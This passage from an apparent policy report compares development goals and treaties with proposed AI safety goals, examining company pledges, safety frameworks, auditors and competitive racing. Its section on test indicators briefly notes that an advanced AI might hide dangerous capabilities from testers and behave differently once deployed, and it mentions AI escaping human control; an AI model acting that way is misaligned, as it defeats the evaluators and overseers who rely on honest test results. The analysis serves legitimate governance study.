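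The OECD puts more weight on coordination within governments. It argues that ministries that plan separately give businesses conflicting incentives, cause problems for one another and commit money to projects that later get in the way. A transport ministry that builds motorways, for example, may undo the benefits of the environment ministry's spending on cleaner air. Rich countries have as much reason to worry about this as poor ones, since OECD members have together achieved only 11 of 114 measurable targets and are close to meeting another 28 by 2030. The 2022 review suggests that coordinating committees alone won't solve the problem, because many governments already have them; someone also needs the authority to tell one ministry to give way to another.

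Dalberg, a consultancy, proposes "governed goals", which would come with a costed list of investments, milestones, sources of money and named people in charge. Officials would track early signals such as budget flows and service quality so they could change course before the final statistics arrived. They would also decide in advance what happens when performance falls below a set level. For example, if too many village water pumps were out of order, extra technicians or money would follow without further political debate.

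Of these proposals, Dalberg's deals most directly with the main weakness of the SDGs: almost nothing happens when a government falls behind. It wouldn't require a treaty for every goal, and different goals could have different arrangements. But governments would have to accept the consequences voluntarily, and the most willing are probably those that already take the goals seriously. The proposal would also make the indicators matter more, giving officials more reason to neglect whatever isn't measured or to adjust the numbers.

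Reformers disagree about indicators for this reason. In *Eyes on the data*, Koerber blames the probable failure of the 2030 Agenda partly on its method of setting goals through indicators, which were supposed to be a basis for political decisions. Abraham recommends that campaigners balance statistics with moral argument and more radical democratic politics. Collecting data is still useful under either position. A government can hardly know whether it is leaving anyone behind without figures on who is poor or out of school, but better figures won't help much if it already knows and doesn't want to act.

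There is little direct evidence for any of these reforms. All seventeen goals share the same weak institutions, so researchers can't compare SDGs that had a strong forum with SDGs that didn't. They could learn more by comparing the 169 targets, for example by checking whether governments did more about targets with a clear number and good data than about vague ones.

Governments also have to decide what comes after 2030. In *Happy birthday Sustainable Development Goals*, Hege and Barchiche (2025) see a choice between extending the current goals, perhaps to 2040, and negotiating new ones. New negotiations could produce a shorter or better-designed list, but they expect that in the current political climate governments would probably retreat from what they promised in 2015. Hege and Barchiche would let different powers pursue the goals in their own ways, and want the European Union to tie its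 support to its own interests, such as secure energy and supply chains. Governments may keep a promise longer if they benefit from it, but they may also concentrate on the goals that serve their interests and neglect the rest, as many already do.

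## Comparisons with binding treaties and with other sets of global goals

The weak effects of the MDGs and SDGs count against governing through goals only if governments had a better alternative. Binding treaties, the obvious alternative, have also had disappointing results outside trade and finance. Other sets of global goals have had mixed results, which give some clues about when goals work.

### The 2022 review of treaties

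*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), led by the global health law scholar Steven Hoffman, was the first review of the quantitative research on whether treaties work. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to be combined, his colleague Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The team analysed 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

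The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade, so the team made the results comparable by converting each one to a Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). Chance alone rarely produces a value above 2 or below −2. The team then combined the results within each of six policy areas.

Only trade and finance treaties had a clear effect in the intended direction, unlike treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, add that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will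 happen if they break them.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. The team counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. These findings are discouraging for the SDGs, which rely on published data and national reviews and have no penalties. Treaties negotiated by a few countries also seemed to do better than those negotiated by hundreds, and 193 countries adopted the SDGs.

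The review also found that treaties appeared to have the largest effects in studies that measured from signing, much smaller effects in those that measured from ratification, and no effect in those that measured from the date the treaty took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiations may matter more than a treaty's legal force, because they bring officials together and attract attention. If so, non-binding goals could have much of the same effect. But governments may also sign treaties when they are changing their policies for other reasons, which would produce the same pattern.

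### How far to trust the review

A Z-statistic shows how confident researchers can be that an effect exists, but not how large it is. If one study finds that a treaty raised trade by 1%, with a standard error of 0.2 points, its Z-statistic is 5. If another finds that a treaty cut deaths in war by 20%, with a standard error of 15 points, its Z-statistic is only 1.3, although the second treaty may have done far more good. Researchers have plentiful data on trade, which tends to reduce standard errors and could explain part of the gap between trade treaties and the rest.

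The review also doesn't show that every treaty outside trade and finance failed. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many either have not worked or have had too little rigorous study. Despite the poor average, the ozone treaty was a great success, leading countries to phase out about 98% of the chemicals it covers.

The finding on enforcement does not fully support Hoffman's advice that new treaties without enforcement are probably not worth the effort. Governments may add penalties when they are already determined to make a treaty work, and that determination could explain the better results. The review team did plan its comparisons by policy area and enforcement in advance and published the plan as *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which makes it less likely that they picked out striking results afterwards.

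Some later evidence is slightly more positive. Böhmelt, in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, studied six international environmental organisations between 2008 and 2018. When an organisation performed better, air pollution fell in the countries it worked with, even after several adjustments for which countries take part. But the effect was small, with the best performance corresponding to about 3% less fine-particle pollution than the worst. Organisations with more independence from governments did better. These results are about organisations rather than treaties, so they only indirectly challenge the review.

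The review did not look at non-binding goals, so it can't show that they do better than treaties. But it weakens the assumption that a treaty on maternal health, for example, would have achieved more than the MDG did.

### Why states keep their treaties

States keep most of the treaties they sign, and some scholars concluded in the early 1990s that enforcement hardly matters. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or events that governments couldn't control, and recommended help and transparency over punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that governments tend to sign treaties they were going to keep anyway.

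Downs and his co-authors compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She finds no more mistakes at their concerts than in a district that made no cuts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a treaty requires a 5% cut in pollution and every member would have made that cut anyway, compliance is perfect but the depth is zero.

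They also argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. To prevent this, each can threaten to suspend the deal if the other cheats. Threatening to suspend it for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut. But even threatening to end it forever can't protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal.

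Political scientists have tried to measure how much selection matters, with mixed results. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein re-examined the International Monetary Fund's Article VIII, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Von Stein found that the promise had little effect beyond the conditions that led countries to make it. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accepting that selection is a problem but objecting to von Stein's statistical method. They argued that a treaty can attract states that were already willing and still hold them to their promise later, for instance when a new government would like to break it.

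Ambitious global goals are easier to agree on than ambitious treaties, because a government can endorse a goal without asking its parliament or risking a penalty. The Paris Agreement is a treaty that combines the two approaches, since its temperature goal doesn't oblige any particular country to cut its emissions by a set amount.

Comparing the share of treaties that states obey with the share of goals they meet makes little sense, because high compliance can overstate the effect of treaties and missed targets can understate the effect of goals.

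### Sixty years of promises on schooling

Governments can easily make ambitious promises without keeping them, and universal primary schooling is a good example. Clemens recounts that governments have promised it at international meetings about once every twenty years since the Second World War. In the early 1960s ministers promised it by 1980. Governments later moved the date to 2000, and then to 2015 under the MDGs. In 2004 Clemens predicted that they would miss that deadline too and set a new one for 2030. They did miss it, and the SDGs set the new deadline at 2030.

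One explanation Clemens offers is that such promises suit everyone who makes them. Ministers in rich countries can offer aid on condition that poor countries show commitment, knowing that they will probably be out of office by the time the money is due. Ministers in poor countries can promise universal schooling in return for large amounts of aid, knowing that little of it will come and that they can blame the shortfall if they miss the goal. Clemens doesn't claim to have shown that this explanation is correct.

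Enrolment rose steadily throughout. Clemens describes the share of children in school, s, in year t with the S-shaped curve

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

where b is the year in which a country reaches 50% and a is the speed of its progress. If each country has its own b but all share a speed of about 0.04, the curve accounts for roughly 90% of the variation in enrolment since 1960. At about that speed, it takes some 28 years to get from 75% to 90%. Before 1914, a comparable rise took about 41 years.

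Education ministers seem to have had limited influence on this speed. Clemens estimates that if a typical country's income per person were $3,060 instead of $4,380, it would have to raise public spending on education from 4% of GDP to 11.3%, the highest level on record, to maintain the same speed. Even that might not be enough, because the estimated effect of spending was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

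Clemens also tested the goal of universal primary enrolment by 2000, which governments set at Jomtien, Thailand, in 1990. He fitted the curve to data up to 1990 and used it to predict enrolment in 2000. The predictions were quite close. Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Latin America did better than predicted but still fell short of the goal.

This suggests that the Jomtien goal had at most a modest effect on enrolment by 2000. It is weaker evidence about the effect of global education goals in general, because governments had been making such promises since the early 1960s and the trend would already include any effect of those promises. Clemens accepts that fewer children might have gone to school without the goals.

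Some countries reported much faster progress, but not all of it was real. Togo reported primary enrolment of 92.3% in 2000, while the World Bank put it at no more than 65%. In Rwanda, more than half of the sharp rise in enrolment in the late 1990s came from pupils repeating a year.

Binding laws on schooling have had a similar selection problem, since even laws that governments can enforce may mostly confirm a change that is already happening. Clemens cites research by the economic historian Claudia Goldin, which found that American states generally made primary school compulsory only after most children were already attending for as long as the law required. Goldin and Lawrence Katz attribute only about 5% of the large rise in American secondary enrolment between 1910 and 1939 to laws on compulsory schooling and child labour.

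### The biodiversity targets for 2020 and 2030

In 2010, after missing an earlier biodiversity target for that year, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a binding treaty, agreed on twenty goals for 2020 called the Aichi targets. The UN's final assessment, the convention's *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020), found that the world had fully met none of the twenty and partly met six. It divided the targets into 60 elements, of which seven were achieved, 38 showed progress, and thirteen showed no progress or moved in the wrong direction. The status of the other two was unknown.

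A target counted as partly met if the world achieved just one of its elements. For example, countries protected enough land and sea to partly meet the target on protected areas, but did not meet its requirements on the quality of protection, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nature* (2020). This may be a substitution effect, since designating a park is easier than stopping people from clearing its forest.

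National plans help explain the poor results. By 2020, 170 countries had updated their biodiversity plans in line with the Aichi targets. Countries reported being on track to meet or exceed 37% of their national targets. But only 23% of the national targets closely matched the global ones, and only about a tenth both resembled a global target and were on track. Countries also made little progress on ending subsidies that harm nature. Governments spent about $500 billion a year on potentially harmful subsidies, while all funding for biodiversity totaled $78 billion to $91 billion.

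The assessment also estimates that two to four times as many birds and mammals would have gone extinct in the 2010s without recent conservation work. Reports on global goals rarely include such a counterfactual. But the estimate is of the effect of conservation work, not of the targets, and some of that work would have happened without them.

The Kunming-Montreal framework of 2022, which succeeded the Aichi targets, has 23 targets for 2030. The main change is closer monitoring of national plans and a global review of progress halfway through. However, governments agreed that this follow-up should be "facilitative, non-intrusive and non-punitive", as a decision of the Convention on Biological Diversity recalls. The review also relies mainly on what governments report about themselves. According to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global Biodiversity Framework* (2026), 125 of the 196 members sent in their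 national reports in time for the review.

The first global review, in October 2026, found the world off track on the 23 targets, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Governments responded with a list of priorities that includes addressing harmful subsidies and giving developing countries more support. Eco-Business' *COP17* judged that the meeting produced few concrete steps against the causes of biodiversity loss. Funding is also far behind. Dialogue Earth (2026) reports that $186 billion was raised between 2020 and 2023, while the target is $200 billion a year by 2030.

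The Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) reported in August that fewer than half of the national targets that match the new framework are on track. Going by the 2020 figures, about four in ten of the matching targets were on track then, so progress doesn't look very different. The comparison is rough, because 2020 was the deadline for the Aichi targets, while the new ones have four years left. Governments have at least learned from the halfway review where they are behind, but it is too early to know whether they will act on it.

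### The children's goals of 1990

The goals of the 1990 World Summit for Children have a much better reputation. Governments promised, among other things, to cut the death rate of children under five by a third by 2000, eradicate polio and guinea worm disease, and virtually eliminate disorders caused by iodine deficiency, which can damage children's brains.

The summit's goals look less successful when judged by child deaths. The annual rates that McArthur and Rasmussen calculated for the 1990s add up to a fall of only about 18% in the average low-income country and 11% in the average country in sub-Saharan Africa. Progress was unusually slow in the first years after the summit, and vaccination rates in low-income countries stagnated. The AIDS epidemic contributed to these poor results, so they may still have been better than they would have been without the summit.

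The narrower health goals went much better. Polio cases fell by about 99% between 1988 and 2000, though the disease still exists, and guinea worm disease also declined steeply. But the World Health Organization's member states had committed to eradicating polio in 1988, and the campaign against guinea worm also began before the summit. The summit may still have brought both efforts money and attention.

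The iodine goal is probably the best evidence of the summit's influence. The main remedy was to add iodine to salt, and governments made universal salt iodisation a separate target a few years after the summit. About a fifth of households in developing countries used iodised salt in 1990, and about two thirds did by 2000. Adding iodine costs very little, and officials often had to persuade only a limited number of salt producers. The timing is consistent with the summit having an effect, but health agencies might have run the same campaign without it. The good reputation of the 1990 goals therefore seems to come mostly from a few health campaigns, some of which were already under way.

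### What the stronger cases have in common

| Commitment | What had to change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | Chemical companies had to switch to substitutes | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Iodised salt (1990s) | Salt producers had to add a cheap ingredient | Large increase |
| Protected areas (Aichi) | Governments had to designate land and sea, then look after it | Area target met, quality target missed |
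| Universal primary schooling | Millions of families had to be able and willing to send their children | Steady progress, repeated missed deadlines |
| Harmful subsidies (Aichi) | Governments had to take money from groups that would resist | Little progress |

Commitments seem to do best when the remedy is known and affordable, relatively few people have to act, and nobody powerful loses much. It also seems to help if others can easily check the result, although the Aichi target on protected areas shows that governments may then do only the part that is easy to check. Whether a commitment is legally binding doesn't predict its success very well. Salt iodisation spread under a non-binding goal, and the review found little effect from many binding treaties.

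This pattern is plausible but tentative. Four features that can each be present or absent make sixteen possible combinations, and the table has only five cases. The features also tend to occur together. Good substitutes existed for the chemicals that the ozone treaty controlled, but the treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it and paid poor countries to comply, so one can't tell how much each of these contributed. It is also easy to find common features in cases whose outcomes are already known. A better test would be to rate a new set of targets on these features before the results are known, then see which targets governments meet. The 23 biodiversity targets for 2030 would be suitable because they range from designating protected areas to cutting subsidies.

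## Whether global goals for AI safety would have the same limits

Governments and AI companies have begun to make non-binding promises about AI safety, the prevention of serious harm from AI systems. The worst harm might come from a system that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that escapes human control. Some people would like to turn these promises into global goals. In other fields, commitments did best when the remedy was known and affordable, few people had to act, nobody powerful lost much, and outsiders could check the result. AI safety clearly meets only one of these conditions, that few people have to act. But AI differs from schooling or child health in many ways, and few authors have directly compared AI safety goals with development goals, so most conclusions about whether the same limits apply are inferences.

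### Proposals for AI safety goals

The closest imitation of the SDGs is a 2025 proposal for an AI governance standard with three broad goals and nine subgoals. Its headings include developing safe AI, stopping bad actors and making society more resilient to disruption. Experts have recommended many measures, from safety research to treaties, and each government must work out for itself which matter most and which depend on others. A shared standard would do some of that work once for everyone. It would also give critics a benchmark for whether a law such as the EU's AI Act goes far enough, which is hard to judge without some account of what would be enough.

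One reader objected that most of the measures in the standard are things a country should do out of self-interest, whatever other countries do. A defender of the standard replied that a single country or even a city could therefore use it, and that an international body could later set minimum objectives with dates. The development record makes the objection look less damaging, since governments find it easiest to pursue goals that benefit their own people. But so far the standard is more a set of possible measures than a list of dated targets, so outsiders have little to check.

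Aspen Digital's *Making the Most of the Global Digital Compact* (2025) suggests that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of governments, companies and other groups, set targets for AI development. A UN scientific panel would turn the SDG indicators into measures of what AI contributes. The targets would cover whether AI helps with problems such as hunger, not whether it is safe, but the two bodies could presumably set and track safety targets too.

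The Dialogue first met in July 2026. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, reports that 170 countries took part. The two writers want the UN to build a common baseline for safety from existing texts, and independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release. An agreed threshold would work much like an SDG target, because a tester could say whether a system had met it.

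UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados. He called on governments to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted the framework within a year. That deadline is for writing the framework and sets no date for making AI safer. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue it.

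The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the UN, but it draws its lessons from nuclear inspections, climate science, trade disputes and health regulations rather than from the development goals.

### What companies and governments have promised

In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to attack their own models to find faults, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it.

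Nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had had only five months to act. Two scorers working separately agreed at first on 76% of the answers, and much of their disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, such as "advancing privacy".

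The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. This is partly a limit of the method, since a company that guards its weights well may not want to explain how, and some of the eleven hardly build models. The average of 92% for labelling AI-made images and sound overstates how well companies did, because many passed by making neither. Among the eight that make them, the average was 84%.

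Twenty companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firms Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed a more specific set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not, including all three Chinese firms.

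The rest of the Seoul pledge is harder to judge, because each company chooses its own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "as appropriate" for important decisions such as pausing development. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

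These scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul pledge, because the criteria are much stricter than the pledge's wording. A framework may also describe a company's actual practices poorly. But the scores suggest that a company can keep the easily checked part of the pledge, by publishing a framework, without committing itself to much.

The White House Accord of September 2026 covers fewer companies. President Trump and six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

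The accord became more like the UN goals in early December, when a government task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for what *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls four central goals. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

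According to allAfrica, French President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call of November 2026. Both the accord and the Paris Call are too recent to have a record of compliance.

### Would they promise only what they already do?

The 2022 review of the SDGs found that governments mostly linked the goals to policies they already had. The company scores suggest something similar. All 16 companies publish what their models can do, which also helps advertise them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap may reflect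 how the companies already operated more than any change the pledge caused. Some scholars make a similar argument about states that sign treaties.

There are no comparable scores from before July 2023, so this remains a suspicion. The Seoul pledge offers slightly better evidence of change. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the pledge drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Up to nine other companies published their first framework afterwards, and some of them may have done so because of Seoul. They may also have been preparing for European law, and publishing a document is one of the easier things a company can do.

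A promise to continue existing practices would still be useful if it stopped companies from dropping good ones under pressure. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without a clear justification. Some companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow and still appear no worse.

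Governments would probably be selective about AI goals too. According to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the United States defers to the market in digital policy, the EU emphasises rights and China insists on state control. Each could pick the goals from a long list that suit its approach and neglect the rest, so a short list would be safer. The United States dismissed the SDGs as "soft global governance" and might reject any list from the UN, but the accord shows that it will accept voluntary goals of its own making.

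### Would effort shift to what the tests measure?

Targets for AI safety would need indicators, and many of these would probably be results on tests for dangerous capabilities. A company might then prepare for the tested dangers and neglect the others, which would be an example of the substitution effect. Most of the published frameworks concentrate on a few known categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and contain almost no commitment to look for dangers that nobody has identified yet. Known dangers are also easier to plan for, so this focus isn't evidence of displacement. But a test-based target would tend to crowd out the search for unknown dangers.

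A global goal for AI safety could draw effort away from work it doesn't measure. How much it did so would depend on whether measured and unmeasured work compete or help each other, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of teachers. Researchers who test a model's hacking skills may discover a different danger, but they are less likely to investigate it if they have three weeks to complete a required set of tests.

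Stelling and colleagues also warn that an advanced AI system might conceal dangerous capabilities from the people testing it. A model that behaves well in a test may then behave differently in use, whereas counting pupils does not change whether they are enrolled. An AI safety indicator could therefore improve without the model becoming safer, even if no one at the company cheats.

A company could meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by hiring one who sees very little, much as Zambia's indicator for attended births did not measure the conditions in which mothers gave birth. A better indicator might be the share of new models that an auditor had examined before release, with full access and the right to publish. A count of reported incidents would be harder to interpret, because a low number might mean that little had gone wrong or that companies had not reported problems.

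None of this is a good argument for vaguer goals. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, because a company can claim credit for almost anything under vague ones. Testers also have an advantage over development statisticians because they can keep some questions secret and replace them often, as exam boards do. Statisticians need stable definitions to compare one year with the next, and replacing test questions likewise makes it harder to tell whether models are becoming safer over time.

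### What would take the place of aid?

Poor governments often responded to the MDGs because donors had money to give. The leading AI companies don't depend on donors, so aid would hardly influence them. The help now under discussion is meant for countries. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give them a basic level of computing power, Xinhua reports, and Guterres has proposed a global fund to build their capacity in AI. This could help a government test models in local languages, in which models often perform worse and can be less safe, but it would give a company in California no reason to hold back a dangerous model.

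Macron's proposal to make agreement with the principles of the Paris Call a condition of market access is a closer substitute. It would work more like the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty, which made it costly to stay outside, than like aid. A company might sign a weak pledge to reach European customers, so the value of the reward would depend on what the pledge required. It would also depend on the size of the market. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants to make the sale of a model conditional on buyers being able to cut it off in an emergency, but a company can give up sales in Barbados more easily than in the EU.

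Concern for their reputations might give AI companies some reason to meet safety goals. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when these affect their hiring or their relations with regulators. That fits Kelley and Simmons's finding that governments responded to a poor rating on human trafficking. AI companies compete hard for researchers, some of whom care about safety, so a bad score could make hiring harder. But neither set of company scores shows whether a low score led any company to improve.

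Companies may also sign pledges to avoid regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. If companies expect to be regulated unless they behave well, that threat backs the voluntary goal, but only while they believe it. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals may struggle to convince them.

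### One dangerous system can undo others' restraint

Partial success under the MDGs was still very valuable. Most African countries missed the target on child deaths, but every country that reduced them saved lives, whatever its neighbours did. Partial success may be less valuable in AI safety. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms could be irreversible or worldwide, which would leave little chance to learn from mistakes. Even so, a goal can be useful if some developers miss it.

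Suppose six companies each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. These numbers are invented and only illustrate how the risks combine.

| What the companies do | Yearly risk from each | Combined yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| None takes extra care | 1% from all six | 5.9% |
| Five take extra care | 0.1% from five, 1% from the sixth | 1.5% |
| Five take extra care and the sixth rushes | 0.1% from five, 5% from the sixth | 5.5% |
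| All six take extra care | 0.1% from all six | 0.6% |

If five of six companies are careful and the sixth changes nothing, the combined risk falls by about three quarters, so partial compliance can be very valuable. Almost all of that gain disappears if the sixth takes advantage of the others' caution to rush. How the holdouts respond therefore matters most. This question hardly arises in development, because no country lets more of its children die in response to a neighbour's success.

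Averages would also track such a goal poorly. In the third row, five of the six companies (83%) meet the standard. That figure would look excellent in an SDG progress report, but the world is hardly safer than before. An AI goal would need indicators for the worst performer and for developers that never signed.

### Waiting can be costly

A holdout might rush because safety measures can make a company lose its lead. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that everyone benefits when a company makes its AI safer, but the company pays the full cost, so each company has a reason to do too little and rely on the others. They add that powerful states acting separately may also push each other to race.

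Business leaders disagree about how dangerous AI is. Several executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). All five companies signed the White House Accord. An agreement that both camps can sign is unlikely to contain much about slowing down. Similarly, every government could accept an SDG on inequality because it bound none of them.

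Whether a non-binding goal could slow AI companies down depends on what they prefer. If two companies are each about to train a more powerful model, and each is willing to wait three months provided the other does, a shared date and a trustworthy inspector may be enough, because neither has a reason to cheat once it knows the other is waiting. If each would rather go ahead while the other waits, each will probably break the agreement as soon as it can. Downs and colleagues' work on treaties suggests that preventing this requires penalties that grow with what each company gives up by waiting.

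Some safety measures don't require such a sacrifice. Protecting model weights from thieves helps the company that does it, and a company loses little by sharing a warning about a newly discovered danger. Voluntary goals seem more promising for these measures than for delay. Some safety research falls in between because, as Blomquist and colleagues note, it also makes AI more capable. A company that shares such research may help a rival catch up.

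### Fifteen years is a long time in AI

The MDGs and the SDGs each covered about fifteen years, and some governments took about ten years to set up institutions for the MDGs. A similar delay would be very damaging in AI. The UN's scientific panel already warned in July 2026 that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

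The details of an AI goal can also go out of date within months. The White House commitments of July 2023 applied to models more powerful than any then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. When more companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one. A UN list that took three years to negotiate, as the SDGs did, might refer to systems that nobody used any more by the time it was adopted.

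But goals can be set and revised quickly. The companies in the White House Accord agreed on deadlines about two months after signing it, and the first deadline was less than four weeks away. A small group can do this much more easily than 193 governments. One could also keep a broad goal fixed, such as independent testing of every powerful model before release, and revise the targets under it every year.

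Frequent revision gives companies more chances to weaken a target. Stelling and colleagues observe that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker target unless the company publishes and explains its changes. Frequent revision also leaves researchers little time to observe a target's effect before someone replaces it. They might have only one or two years of data on an AI goal, while evaluators of the MDGs struggled even with fifteen.

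### Fewer people to persuade

The best reason to expect more from AI goals than from the SDGs is probably that only a few companies develop frontier AI. Universal schooling depends on governments, teachers and millions of families, while a few executives can decide whether to release a model. Salt iodisation similarly depended on relatively few producers. The AI companies that matter most also did best under the 2023 commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

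Members of a small group can also see more easily who has broken a promise. Blomquist and colleagues add that a powerful state may gain so much from a global benefit that it provides the benefit whether or not others help. By that logic, a leading country might pay for AI safety research or enforce standards mainly to protect itself, and everyone else would benefit too.

The drawback is that each refusal matters more. No Chinese company signed the White House Accord, and the three that signed the Seoul commitments hadn't published frameworks by late 2025. But the Chinese government, which didn't sign the governments' declaration at Seoul, did sign the one at the next summit, in Paris in 2025. The group of companies may also grow if powerful systems become cheaper to build, and an agreement among today's leaders would then cover less and less of the risk.

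### Outside auditors

Governments write their own SDG reviews. An outside auditor could do much better, particularly one who can examine a model before release. Outside audits would also require something new of companies. In their published frameworks, seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed made no commitment to internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. If the six companies in the accord hire serious auditors by the deadline, that would be better evidence of an effect than most of the evidence for the SDGs, although researchers would still have to check which companies already had auditors or planned to hire them anyway.

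An auditor that a company pays and can replace has a conflict of interest much like the one the World Bank had over its Doing Business ranking. Testing every system against the same agreed thresholds, as Finlay and Bogantes Zamora suggest, would help because it would make a lenient auditor easier to spot.

### Promises as a step towards law

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* argues that treaties take so long to negotiate and ratify that they will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, so progress will depend at first on non-binding agreements. Treaties outside trade and finance also have a weak record, especially those without enforcement. Over the next few years, the realistic alternative to AI goals may therefore often be national law or nothing.

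Non-binding promises can also prepare the way for law, and there is more evidence of this in AI than for most of the SDGs. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework that meets specified criteria. A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. The Seoul commitments gave lawmakers a document that companies had already agreed to produce and shared terms for describing it, though lawmakers might have required something similar without them.

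Pledges can also delay legislation. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments promised to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, and a government satisfied with a pledge may feel less need to regulate. Ralston and Taggart raise the same worry about voluntary partnerships on plastic waste. Under the California law, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to make the framework vaguer. Legal minimum requirements for frameworks, like the criteria in the EU's code, would limit how vague the frameworks could be.
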